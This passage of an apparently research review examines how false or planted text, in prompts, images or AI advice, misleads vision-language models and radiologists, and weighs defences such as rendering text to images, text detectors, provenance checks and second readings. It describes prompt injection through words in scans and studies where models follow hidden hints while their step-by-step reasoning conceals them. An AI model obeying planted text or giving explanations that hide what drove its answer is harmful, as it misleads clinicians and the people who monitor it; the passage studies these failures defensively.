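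*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to training. Developers teach models to follow instructions almost entirely with typed examples, and use images mostly as material to describe or answer questions about. The difference is largely absent before this training, and further training on harmless instructions in images reduces it. The researchers used the difference as a defence by converting all untrusted text to images before the model receives it. In one test, this cut the success rate of planted commands from 75 percent to zero for GPT-5.4 mini and from 98 to 55 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They state that the defence does not protect against attacks that arrive as images, as false text in a scan does.

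The results are compatible because both studies measured whether models follow commands, while Akbasli and colleagues' false report mainly tested whether models accept a claim. Converting documents to images is useful as a defence only because models still use the facts in them. When Liu and colleagues asked six models ordinary questions about the documents, the models' scores with page images were 93 to 102 percent of their scores with text. The models would presumably have used a false statement on the page too.

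The surgical experiment allows a rough check, because Zhang, Qadir and colleagues also typed false claims into the prompt. These are the average accuracies over all eight tasks:

| Model | No false claim | Typed claim | Claim on the screen throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |

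False claims did about as much damage when written into the image as when typed, whereas Liu and colleagues found a much larger gap for the milder commands. The wording differed between the two versions, so small differences mean little. Putting false evidence in the image instead of the typed text seems to do little to reduce its effect on the model.

### How words in pixels reach the answer

In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) searched five open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, for the layers where the language model turns words in an image into something it can use. They took photographs of signs, labels or screens and made copies with the words painted out. Then they subtracted the model's internal vectors for each copy from those for the original, which left mainly the effect of the words. These differences lay along a few directions, and in one model a single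 direction accounted for 72.9 percent of their variation. They then removed the main directions from the model's vectors, layer by layer, and tested whether it could still read.

Reading depended heavily on particular layers. In Qwen3-VL-4B, removing the directions lowered reading accuracy most at layer 18 of 36, by 69.6 points. In InternVL3.5-4B, the largest drop was 75.3 points, at layer 2. As a control, the researchers painted out areas without words, and removing the resulting directions lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

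Steinberg and Gal think that where a model reads text in an image depends on how it takes in the image. InternVL3.5 receives all the visual information at the start of the language model and has to process the words immediately. Qwen3-VL adds visual information at several early layers and seems to finish reading later. After that, the remaining layers can use the content of both a label in the picture and the typed prompt, which would explain how a few words in a corner of a scan can change the diagnosis. However, the experiments used everyday scenes and documents and did not include scans or attacks.

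Liu and colleagues found that a command in an image is harder to isolate than a typed one. They blocked the rest of Qwen3-VL-8B from attending to the tokens at the command's position. The model then stopped following typed commands but still followed commands in page images almost as often as before, with the rate falling from 53 to 47 percent for one command and from 79 to 76 percent for the other. The image encoder had already spread information about the command to other parts of the page, and the model stopped following it only when the researchers blocked the whole page. Discarding the visual tokens that cover false text may therefore be too late. Removing the words from the pixels before encoding is safer.

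### Warnings and filters

Warnings in the prompt are easy to add, but they recovered only half of the lost accuracy in Akbasli and colleagues' experiment and none of it in the pen-mark experiment. Lee and colleagues' most effective instruction, to rely on the image if the text disagreed with it, works only if the model detects the disagreement. In the pen-mark study, the researchers asked the models to flag anything suspicious or conflicting, but the models flagged wrongly labelled slides significantly more often than unlabelled ones in only one of three tasks.

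Software can also look for text before the model receives the image. Paul and colleagues' text detector flagged 83 percent of the skin photographs that contained false text, with a threshold set to flag 5 percent of clean ones. If one photograph in 1,000 contains false text, such a detector raises about 60 false alarms for every real attack it finds. That would be tolerable if the software automatically blanked out the suspected text, but not if someone had to investigate every alarm.

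Removing text is easiest in skin photographs, which rarely need to contain words. X-rays have side markers and slides have pen marks, and a text detector can't distinguish the true ones from the false. Blanking out all of them would remove the true ones too, along with any anatomy they cover. Losing the pen marks might matter less than the accuracy figures suggest, because a model that scores 100 percent by copying a pathologist's label adds nothing to what the pathologist already knew.

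Developers could also suppress reading inside the model by removing the directions that Steinberg and Gal identified. In Qwen3-VL-4B, this did little harm to other abilities, and one version of the method raised accuracy at counting objects from 91 to 96 percent. In InternVL3.5-4B, it lowered accuracy on spatial questions from 69 to 25 percent, probably because reading and general vision are hard to separate so early in the network. Developers would have to check each model separately, and nobody has yet shown that the method stops false text from changing a diagnosis.

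A gentler approach is to keep the text but label it as untrusted, so the model could still use side markers and genuine notes with caution. But Liu and colleagues' transcript experiment suggests that copying the text from the scan into the typed prompt could make a planted command much more effective. Qwen3-VL-8B followed commands far more often when given a transcript than when given the page it came from.

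### Where the text came from

Akbasli and colleagues recommend provenance controls, which track where each input came from. These address false evidence more directly than a warning does. The system could check whether a radiologist wrote "tumour present" about this patient, rather than judge whether the claim is plausible. It could also treat as unreliable any words added to the file after it left the scanner. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues similarly recommend securing the connection between the surgical camera and the model. None of these experiments tested provenance controls, which would not catch honest mistakes such as a pathologist's genuine label on the wrong slide.

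### Comparing two readings

A hospital could also compare the model's answer with a second answer, but this fails if the same text makes both wrong. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues had a second copy of each model check the first copy's answer and search the image for malicious content. This check did not help Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core.

Using a different kind of model for the second answer may not help either. Paul and colleagues built a system with two parts. One found similar photographs in a reference collection and took their majority diagnosis, and the other, a VLM, examined the photograph and the matches. Each part had to answer "cancer" or "not cancer", so they agreed whenever both were wrong. In a version that cropped the photograph to the lesion before looking for matches, at least one part was wrong in most cases. Both were wrong in 71 percent of the cases with at least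 one wrong answer, so comparing the answers could reveal at most 29 percent of these failures.

When the system searched with the whole photograph instead, the same comparison could reveal up to 57 percent. Shrinking the whole photograph made the text too small for the search model to read reliably, so the search model and the VLM were wrong together less often. On clean photographs the two versions were about equally accurate, at 77.2 and 76.6 percent, so a hospital that tested them only on clean images would have no reason to prefer the safer one.

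The second reading should therefore come from the image after the software has removed the text. How well this works depends on how accurately the model reads the scan. With Akbasli and colleagues' median figures, a reading of the image alone would contradict 59 percent of texts that falsely report a tumour and miss the other 41 percent. It would also contradict 21 percent of true reports. If the model had a sensitivity and specificity of 95 percent, the check would miss only 5 percent of false reports and contradict 5 percent of true ones.

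Even a good check only shows that the text and the image disagree. Someone still has to find out which is right, and Akbasli and colleagues want hospitals to require a person to verify the result.

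## Reviewers who see a machine's verdict before judging the image

Someone checking an AI's reading of a scan usually sees the AI's conclusion before or beside the image. That conclusion can sway the reviewer much as a referrer's note can. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in doctors using decision software.

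The form of the AI's output may matter. Some software only marks or scores suspicious areas, while other software gives a diagnosis and a written argument for it.

### Cancers that the AI did not mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader interpreted 60 mammograms unaided, then the same mammograms six weeks later with commercial AI software.

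Cameras recorded where the reviewers looked in both rounds. The software outlined every area it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers chose cases on which the software was often wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

| Cases | Measure | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers that the AI missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
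| 14 healthy cases that the AI marked | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |

The typical reader therefore found 10 of the 14 missed cancers alone and only 5 or 6 with the AI.

In the second row, oddly, the AI's false alarms made the readers less likely to raise one themselves. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy mammogram with three AI marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without the AI, and two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured readers about areas that had worried them the first time.

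Alternatively, the readers may have been generally less willing to recall women in the second round. This criterion shift would explain both rows of the table, even if the missing marks had no special effect. Every reader worked unaided first, so ruling this out would require a comparison group that read twice without AI.

The eye-tracking results are weaker than the accuracy results. On the missed cancers, the readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Pauses also shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but Taib and colleagues' abstract reports this for the healthy cases that the AI had marked, while AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that correct suggestions did not change how readers looked at the images.

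Over a 30-second reading, the lower rate means about one fewer pause. That pause might have landed on the tumour, but a 6 percent reduction seems too small to explain losing almost half of the cancers the readers had found. The readers probably also judged what they saw differently, as many of Fawver and colleagues' radiologists may have done when the history was wrong.

Some trust in the software was reasonable, since an unmarked mammogram is normally less likely to show cancer. That was not true in this set, because the AI correctly marked 65 percent of the cancers but raised false alarms on 70 percent of the healthy cases. The readers could not easily discover this, because nobody gave them the right answers between cases.

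### What correct marks are worth

The 32-point fall covers only cancers that the AI missed, so it is not the net effect of using the AI. If the AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers and readers' detection of those 10 falls by 32 points, readers miss 3.2 more cancers. To offset that, the AI's marks would have to raise their detection of the other 90 by about 3.6 points. If the share of missed cancers were as high as in Taib and colleagues' set, the gain would have to be 17 points.

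AI could plausibly raise radiologists' sensitivity by a few percentage points. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms in an experiment had a sensitivity of 81.7 percent unaided and 87.2 percent with AI. The researchers described these results as comparable, and reading times were about the same. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) says that the AI improved detection accuracy in this experiment and helped radiologists pay more attention to suspicious areas.

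The benefit of AI may depend on who is reading the image. In a study covered by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the recall rate rose from 9.06 to 10.4 percent with AI, and the share of recalled patients who had cancer rose from 3.38 to 3.89 percent. Multiplying the two gives about four cancers found per 1,000 screenings instead of three. The gains were mostly among general radiologists, and breast specialists' results did not change significantly. Withholding the AI's marks would therefore hurt general radiologists' results much more than specialists'.

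Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors set their software to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers can dismiss false marks. They also warn against adding marks. Readers took a median of 25 seconds over cases with no marks and 34 seconds over those with four or more, though some of the extra time may have been because those breasts were more complicated.

### Suggested ratings and boxes

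A suggested rating gives the reviewer an answer to copy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was an AI's. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

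The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. These gaps combine the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate how much wrong suggestions reduce accuracy compared with reading alone. Experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, but the most experienced group still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with one.

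Showing the reasons for a suggestion might help reviewers catch errors. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes a test of this with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was correct three-quarters of the time. Some advice came with a box around the important area, and some with similar images from earlier cases.

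| Explanation | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Similar earlier images | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped when the advice was correct, and there was no evidence that either kind of explanation worked better when it was wrong. Physicians also accepted advice faster when it came with a box, whether or not it was correct. Combining the two columns in the proportions the researchers used gives the physicians' overall accuracy with boxes:

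0.75 × 92.8 + 0.25 × 23.6 ≈ 75.5 percent.

Someone who copied the AI would have scored 75 percent. The physicians corrected some of the AI's errors, but they rejected nearly as much good advice, so their review added almost nothing to accuracy. The figures do not show how they would have done without the AI, and the X-rays with wrong advice may have been harder to read.

### Diagnoses explained in prose

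In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to receive no advice or one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in their diagnosis.

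| Advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a reason | 65% for the first | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct even though the diagnosis was wrong.

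Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists identify the AI's errors. It did compared with the list of five, but radiologists who received a bare diagnosis rejected wrong advice about as often. The advantage over a bare diagnosis seems to have come from correct advice. The step-by-step version was right in 16 cases and the bare diagnosis in 15, and radiologists accepted correct diagnoses 91 to 94 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 81 to 90 percent without it.

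The researchers tried to control for the difference in the AI's accuracy in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for accuracy. The advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong, but this also removed the cases where the format could have mattered most.

Many radiologists evidently went no further than the first diagnosis on the list. "Followed" in the table means giving that diagnosis, and in three of the seven cases where it was wrong, the right one came second. The list may also have done badly because five options look like a complete set, which discourages a radiologist from thinking of a sixth, but that wouldn't explain these three cases.

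The experiment is also weaker evidence about checking images than one might expect from a study of radiologists. In one case, the description already states that an MRI showed a mass behind the eye and that other scans showed numerous masses in the liver. A radiologist could check much of the AI's reasoning against this text without interpreting a scan. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so here too, reviewers lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than they gained by catching errors.

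### Does the reasoning reveal a hint?

An AI's step-by-step reasoning is a useful check on its answer only if it reflects what determined that answer. A model that took "pneumonia" from the referrer's note could still write a convincing description of an opacity.

In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) planted hints in the text and images of chest X-ray questions and examined the explanations of six models. A model that mentioned a hint did not necessarily base its explanation on the X-ray, and text hints changed the explanations more than visual ones did. Commercial models scored 25.0 percent and open models 1.4 percent on attribution, which concerns whether an explanation identifies what influenced the answer. Some open models answered as accurately as the commercial ones, so accuracy is a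 poor guide to whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

A simpler experiment shows how misleading a hint can be. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colour of a polygon and hinted at a wrong answer. They used 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without a hint.

| Hint | Chose the suggested wrong answer | Did so without mentioning any hint |
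|---|---|---|
| Marks in the image | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Marks in the image and a text suggestion | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

A reviewer who looked only for unmentioned hints would conclude that the model had improved, although it made more errors. In the second row, 35 of the 49 explanations were also incomplete because they mentioned the text but not the marks. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) likewise found in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that models mention subtle hints in an image much less often than explicit ones in text.

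Asking for evidence does not reliably fix this. Rahimiakbar and colleagues told the model to cite visual evidence and acknowledge any hints. On 40 matched polygon scenes, it mentioned a hint in every wrong answer but still gave the suggested answer in 39 scenes, the same number as before. On recoloured photographs, the same request raised the rate of suggested wrong answers from 83 to 95 percent.

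Small tests of commercial models gave mixed results. GPT-6 Luna chose the hinted answer in 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity and never mentioned the hints. But it did not follow them on any of the 48 recoloured photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the hints on 20 of 42 polygons and mentioned them every time.

Longer reasoning can make the reviewer's job harder. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) studied 18 models and found that those trained to reason mention hints more often. But their long, fluent explanations can seem to rely on the image even when the answer follows the text. The shorter explanations from models without this training more often expose a contradiction with the image. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that a model may also reason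 correctly and then abruptly change its answer, which is another possible warning sign.

### Models as reviewers

Models also review the work of other AI systems, such as agents that shop on a website. In published tests, models that judged agents from records of their actions and screens too often approved failed work. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, found that some of these models detected only half of the failures and wrote reasoning to justify their wrong verdicts. These tests do not show how much an agent's own account of its work sways the models that judge it.

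Andrade and colleagues improved the judges by splitting the judgment into two steps. The model first saw only the task and the opening screen, and described what successful behaviour would look like. It then judged the full record against that description. This raised the failure detection rate by up to 25 percentage points.

### Judging the image first

The equivalent for a radiologist is to judge the scan before seeing the AI's verdict. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. But a trial that Pesapane led found that it gave little protection.

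AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the trial, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI ratings, then with ratings and heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. The researchers secretly shifted 30 percent of the ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw a false rating first, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1 percent). When they judged the mammogram first, they changed a correct judgement to match the false rating in 61 of 180 (33.9 percent).

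The two rates measure slightly different things, because the first can include radiologists who would have chosen the wrong category anyway, and the second leaves out anyone whose first judgement was wrong. Still, a difference of four readings is not evidence of a useful effect. The physicians in the chest X-ray experiment also saw each image before the advice, and only about a quarter of their diagnoses were right when the advice was wrong.

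Judging the image first could also make the AI's advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors received them before forming a hypothesis but did little afterwards. Similarly, a history given after viewing did not significantly help Berbaum and colleagues' readers. Suppose the 2.2-point difference in Pesapane's trial is real and an AI is wrong in 10 percent of cases. Judging first would then prevent about 2 errors per 1,000 mammograms. If it also made correct advice less effective, a quarter-point loss of accuracy in the other 90 percent of cases would cancel the gain.

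The heatmaps seemed to work much better, cutting the two rates to 17.8 and 17.2 percent. But the radiologists always saw them in the last round, when they had more practice. The researchers had also altered the ratings, while the heatmaps presumably still reflected the AI's original analysis, so the two may have visibly conflicted. When an AI makes a genuine mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may support it. This could be why boxes didn't protect against wrong advice about chest X-rays.

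A written first judgement is still useful because it lets a hospital calculate its own staff's switch-to-wrong rate once it knows the patients' outcomes. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's, then gave their reasons for any changes. Some changed a rating because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

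### Revealing context in stages

Some forensic laboratories have a more elaborate procedure for making examiners judge first. An examiner analyses a crime-scene fingerprint and records its features before seeing the suspect's print, and receives other details of the case later or not at all. This order keeps the suspect's print from influencing which features the examiner finds.

A radiologist can't copy this procedure unchanged, because some context, such as where a foot hurts, helps with the search and should come early. A verdict of "no fracture" doesn't help with the search and could wait until the radiologist has recorded a first reading. An AI's marks direct the search but also carry a conclusion, so they could come second, as a prompt to look again. None of the experiments above tested this full sequence, and the results on judging first suggest that its benefit could be small.

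### Saying where a claim came from

One trial gives some support for telling reviewers who made a claim. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reading came from either an AI or another radiologist, and the researchers randomly revealed or concealed which. When the AI had read first, the second readers corrected an error in 19.1 percent of all readings if they knew the source and 13.6 percent if they did not.

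The second readers were also about twice as likely to reach the right decision after a wrong AI reading as after a wrong human one. This looks like the opposite of automation bias, possibly because the AI's errors were easier to spot. Its specificity was 71.5 percent, compared with 84.5 percent for the human first readers, and many of its false alarms were harmless calcium deposits. The second readers rejected 63 percent of its false alarms about large deposits but only 21 percent of those about masses. One of the researchers works for the AI's maker.

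Despite the greater scrutiny, final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8 percent) than when a radiologist did (85.0 percent). As in Taib and colleagues' experiment, misses were a bigger problem than false alarms. Across both kinds of first reader, the second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers, some of which were no doubt hard for anyone to see. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly.

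A label could show what a claim is based on as well as who made it. If an AI's "pneumonia" came mostly from the referrer's note, this would help the radiologist avoid counting the note twice. The model's own explanation doesn't reliably show what its answer was based on, so the software would have to run the model again without the note and show the radiologist both answers.

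## How the errors of models and radiologists compare

Incorrect text lowers the accuracy of both models and radiologists, but most experiments have tested only one of the two. A fair comparison would give both the same scans with the same misleading notes, and we found no study that does this. The closest studies give both the same X-rays without a note, the same scans with a question that contains a false premise, or the same written case with a distracting detail.

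### The same X-rays without a note

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether one shows pulmonary edema. Five were VLMs, two were language models that received only the question, and one was a classifier that received only the image. On 200 cases, half of which had the finding in question, two radiologists were right 86 and 82 percent of the time, while the systems were right 50 to 73 percent of the time.

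False alarms account for most of this gap. The four systems whose answers depended on the image in a sensible way detected 73 to 95 percent of the findings, about as many as the radiologists (86 and 90 percent). But they also reported the finding in 40 to 49 percent of the X-rays that lacked it, compared with 14 and 26 percent for the radiologists. The radiologists saw sharper images (512 by 512 pixels instead of 224 by 224), which may have helped them. Some of the radiologists' "errors" are probably mistakes in the labels, which mostly came from software that searched the original reports.

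A system can answer many of these questions correctly without an X-ray. A version of MedGemma that received only the question scored 55 percent on the full set of 2,548 questions. Three VLMs did better, at 58 to 69 percent, and two did worse. The text-only model answered yes to nearly every question about a finding, so it scored 92 percent on the part of the set where every finding was present.

To test whether the VLMs used the image, Lotfinia and colleagues kept the question and replaced the X-ray with one from a patient with the opposite label. This reversed the right answer, but the three better VLMs kept about half of the answers they originally got right. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes regardless of the image. Mistral-Small-4's answers changed about as often when the new X-ray had the same label as when it had the opposite one.

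The radiologists did not take this test, but their results on the 200 cases give a rough idea of how they would have done. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate gives 0 for a reader who ignores the image and 100 for a perfect one. The radiologists scored 72 and 64 on those cases, while the three better VLMs scored 23 to 31 on the replacement X-rays.

These VLMs therefore get much weaker evidence from the image. Under the cue-combination formula, that alone would make them follow a misleading note more often than a radiologist would, even if both weighted text and image in the same way.

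### A false premise in the question

*MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models and one radiologist on questions with a false premise. One question was "How large is the left apical pneumothorax?", about an X-ray that showed air around the top of the right lung. Each question had five options, one of which rejected the premise. The radiologist failed to choose that option in 5.8 percent of cases, and the models failed to choose it in 22 percent (Claude Opus 4.7) to 63 percent (Qwen3.5-9B).

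Jiang and colleagues also sorted the cases by how much harm a wrong answer could do. The lowest tier has questions about things like the body part shown, and the middle tier has questions about whether a finding is present. For these two tiers, the table compares ordinary questions with questions that contain a false premise.

| Reader | Lowest tier: ordinary questions right | Lowest tier: false premises accepted | Middle tier: ordinary questions right | Middle tier: false premises accepted |
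|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 100% | 0% | 96% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 4% | 81% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 6% | 73% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 14% | 52% | 68% |

The models accepted few false premises about images they could read easily and many more about images they could not. Poor reading doesn't explain all of these errors, though. GPT-5.5 answered 73 percent of the ordinary middle-tier questions correctly but accepted 55 percent of the false premises, so it probably accepted many about images it could read.

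The human figure comes from one radiologist, who answered every version of every case, including versions with part of the image hidden, and so could learn to recognise both the images and the trick. The models did not have this advantage because they received each question separately. They also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

### Biases from human psychology

RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes an experiment in which Dietrich and colleagues wrote prompts modelled on biases in human reasoning. Ten models answered 400 questions like those in radiology board exams, half of which included images. The figures are average accuracies.

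| Prompt | Text questions | Questions with images |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Confident, expert-like statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| Hint that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Prominent but misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |

On the questions with images, the models scored below the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four options, so the prompts must have steered them towards wrong answers and not merely confused them. Telling the models to look for misleading cues recovered 15.8 points on these questions, and showing them one example of the error recovered 24.9.

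The larger effect on questions with images might mean that words override what a model gets from the picture. But the models were already much less accurate on those questions under the neutral prompt, so many of their answers had little support. Although the biases have human names, no radiologists received these prompts, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have made the same mistakes.

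Nadkarni and Omar compared people with models in *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, but they used written cases without images. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, cough and muscle pain for five days. A second version adds that he returned from Nigeria about a week earlier. The researchers count a common respiratory infection as the correct answer in both versions, although the added detail suggests malaria.

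Without such details, clinicians and models almost never chose the suggested diagnosis. With them, the 47 clinicians chose it in 28 percent of their answers and the 22 models in 85 percent. The three strongest models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose it in 59 percent.

The choice of cases may have exaggerated this gap, because the clinicians answered only 21 of the models' 100 cases. On those 21, the added detail raised the rate of choosing the suggested diagnosis by 59 points for the three strongest models and by 26 for the clinicians. Over all 100 cases, the models' rate rose by only 28 points, which implies a rise of about 20 on the other 79. In those 79 cases, the models often chose the suggested diagnosis even without the detail, so there was less room for a rise. It is unknown how the clinicians would have done on them.

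The added details were also true, so the experiment tests how much weight a reader gives to a real fact. It is reasonable for a doctor to worry about malaria in a feverish patient just back from Nigeria. Nadkarni and Omar defend the answers they count as correct by noting that clinicians chose them 86 percent of the time without the added detail, but that does not show whether the answers should stay the same with it. The participants' listed specialties do not include radiology, and the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning.

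### Why the two headline falls cannot be ranked

In Fawver and colleagues' study, radiologists were about 40 percent less accurate when the history was wrong. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 65 percentage points when Restrepo and colleagues gave it another patient's text. These figures don't show that wrong text affected the model more, because they measure different things. The radiologists' figure may be a relative fall and comes from 16 musculoskeletal cases, while GPT-5's comes from yes-or-no questions about 1,000 chest X-rays.

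The text matters even more than the units. Suppose a model ignores every image and always follows the text, and that the text leads it to the right answer with probability *a*. On a yes-or-no question, replacing the text with that of a patient who has the opposite label lowers its accuracy from *a* to 1 − *a*, a fall of

2*a* − 1.

If *a* is 0.83, as it was for GPT-5, the fall is 66 points. If the text is a vague history and *a* is 0.60, the fall for the same model is 20 points. The model would then look more resistant to false text than the radiologists, even though it never used an image. The text in Restrepo and colleagues' study was probably the radiologist's full report, whereas Fawver and colleagues gave their radiologists only a history.

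### Evidence that did not decide the answer

Models and radiologists often have the right evidence available when they give the wrong answer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues could recover a banana's true colour from a model's internal vectors regardless of which colour the model gave. In Fawver and colleagues' experiment, most errors came after the radiologist had looked at the abnormality long enough to take it in. Neither result shows that the model or the radiologist used that evidence.

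One way to test this in both models and radiologists is to hide part of the image. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. Hiding that region changed 38 percent of one radiologist's correct answers and 13 percent of the other's. For the three VLMs that used the image, it changed 21 to 28 percent.

When these VLMs correctly detected a finding, they seem to have depended on the marked region about as much as the radiologists did. The comparison is rough because the two radiologists differed so much, and one of them judged that only half of the marks covered the finding's main location. It also included no misleading text, so we can't tell from it how the models or the radiologists would have weighed that region against a false note.

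### Clear images

Text has less effect on both models and radiologists when the image is clear, and this is the closest match between them. Models followed the text more when the image was blurred, and they followed false object counts in the text more often when there were many objects. For radiologists, clinical information was associated with much better detection of strokes on CT but barely any difference on MRI, which shows early strokes far more clearly. Knowing where a tumour later appeared helped radiologists mainly with the less obvious nodules.

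However, the stroke and tumour results concern text that helped, and Norman and colleagues gave false histories only with ambiguous films. It is therefore still unclear how much less likely a false note is to mislead a radiologist when the film is clear.

### Experience and model size

Experience does not protect radiologists consistently. It made no difference in Fawver and colleagues' experiment but helped somewhat against false AI ratings of mammograms. Among Nadkarni and Omar's participants, medical students chose the suggested diagnosis in 42 percent of their answers, residents in 16 percent and fully trained doctors in 29 percent, so the rate did not fall steadily with training. These groups were small, and differences in recruitment could explain the pattern, since the rate was 41 percent in the United States and 13 percent in Israel.

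The effect of model size depends on the task. The table shows how often three versions of GPT-5.4 followed misleading text in the two experiments.

| Model | False premises about images accepted | Suggested diagnosis chosen in written cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 50% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52% | 83% |

The largest version did best with images and worst with written cases. One explanation is that a larger model reads images better, which helps it reject a false premise only when there is an image to check. If so, a larger model gets stronger evidence from images but isn't generally less inclined to follow text. Newer models weren't consistently better either. GPT-5.5 chose the suggested diagnosis much less often than GPT-5.4 did (54 percent), but it accepted more false premises about images (37 percent).

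### Useful context

True clinical information helps both models and radiologists. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, it raised the models' accuracy from 10.6 to 24.0 percent, though it also turned some correct diagnoses into wrong ones. Leslie and colleagues found that it likewise improved some of the radiologists' CT reports and made others worse.

The models may have gained mostly by diagnosing from the text. They often justified a diagnosis by the patient's symptoms or age, even when this information was vague, without mentioning any feature of the image. Some of the radiologists' gains may have come the same way. But some context clearly helps radiologists find abnormalities. For example, a drawing that marked the site of pain helped them detect fractures in foot X-rays.

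A similar cue made little difference to models' accuracy. When Lee and colleagues added an arrow pointing at the abnormality, their ten models named the right condition in 22 percent of cases on average, compared with 24 percent without any context. The two averages cover slightly different sets of cases, because X-rays without an abnormality could not be given an arrow. The tasks also differ. The radiologists only had to detect a fracture, whereas the models had to choose among twelve labels, and an arrow may show where an abnormality is without helping a model identify it.

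### Doubting the source

Models respond differently to the same suggestion depending on its source. *ROUNDS* (2026) gave seven models written cases followed by the same wrong diagnosis, attributed either to a clinician or to a layperson. On a set of dermatology cases, average accuracy was 34 percent with the clinician's suggestion and 61 percent with the layperson's. Med42-70B, a medical model, had the largest gap, at 14 and 72 percent.

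The source of a false hint can greatly change how much it sways a model. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), a false answer attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing that answer by 71 points. The increase was 53 points when the source was neutral and 4 points when it was a patient.

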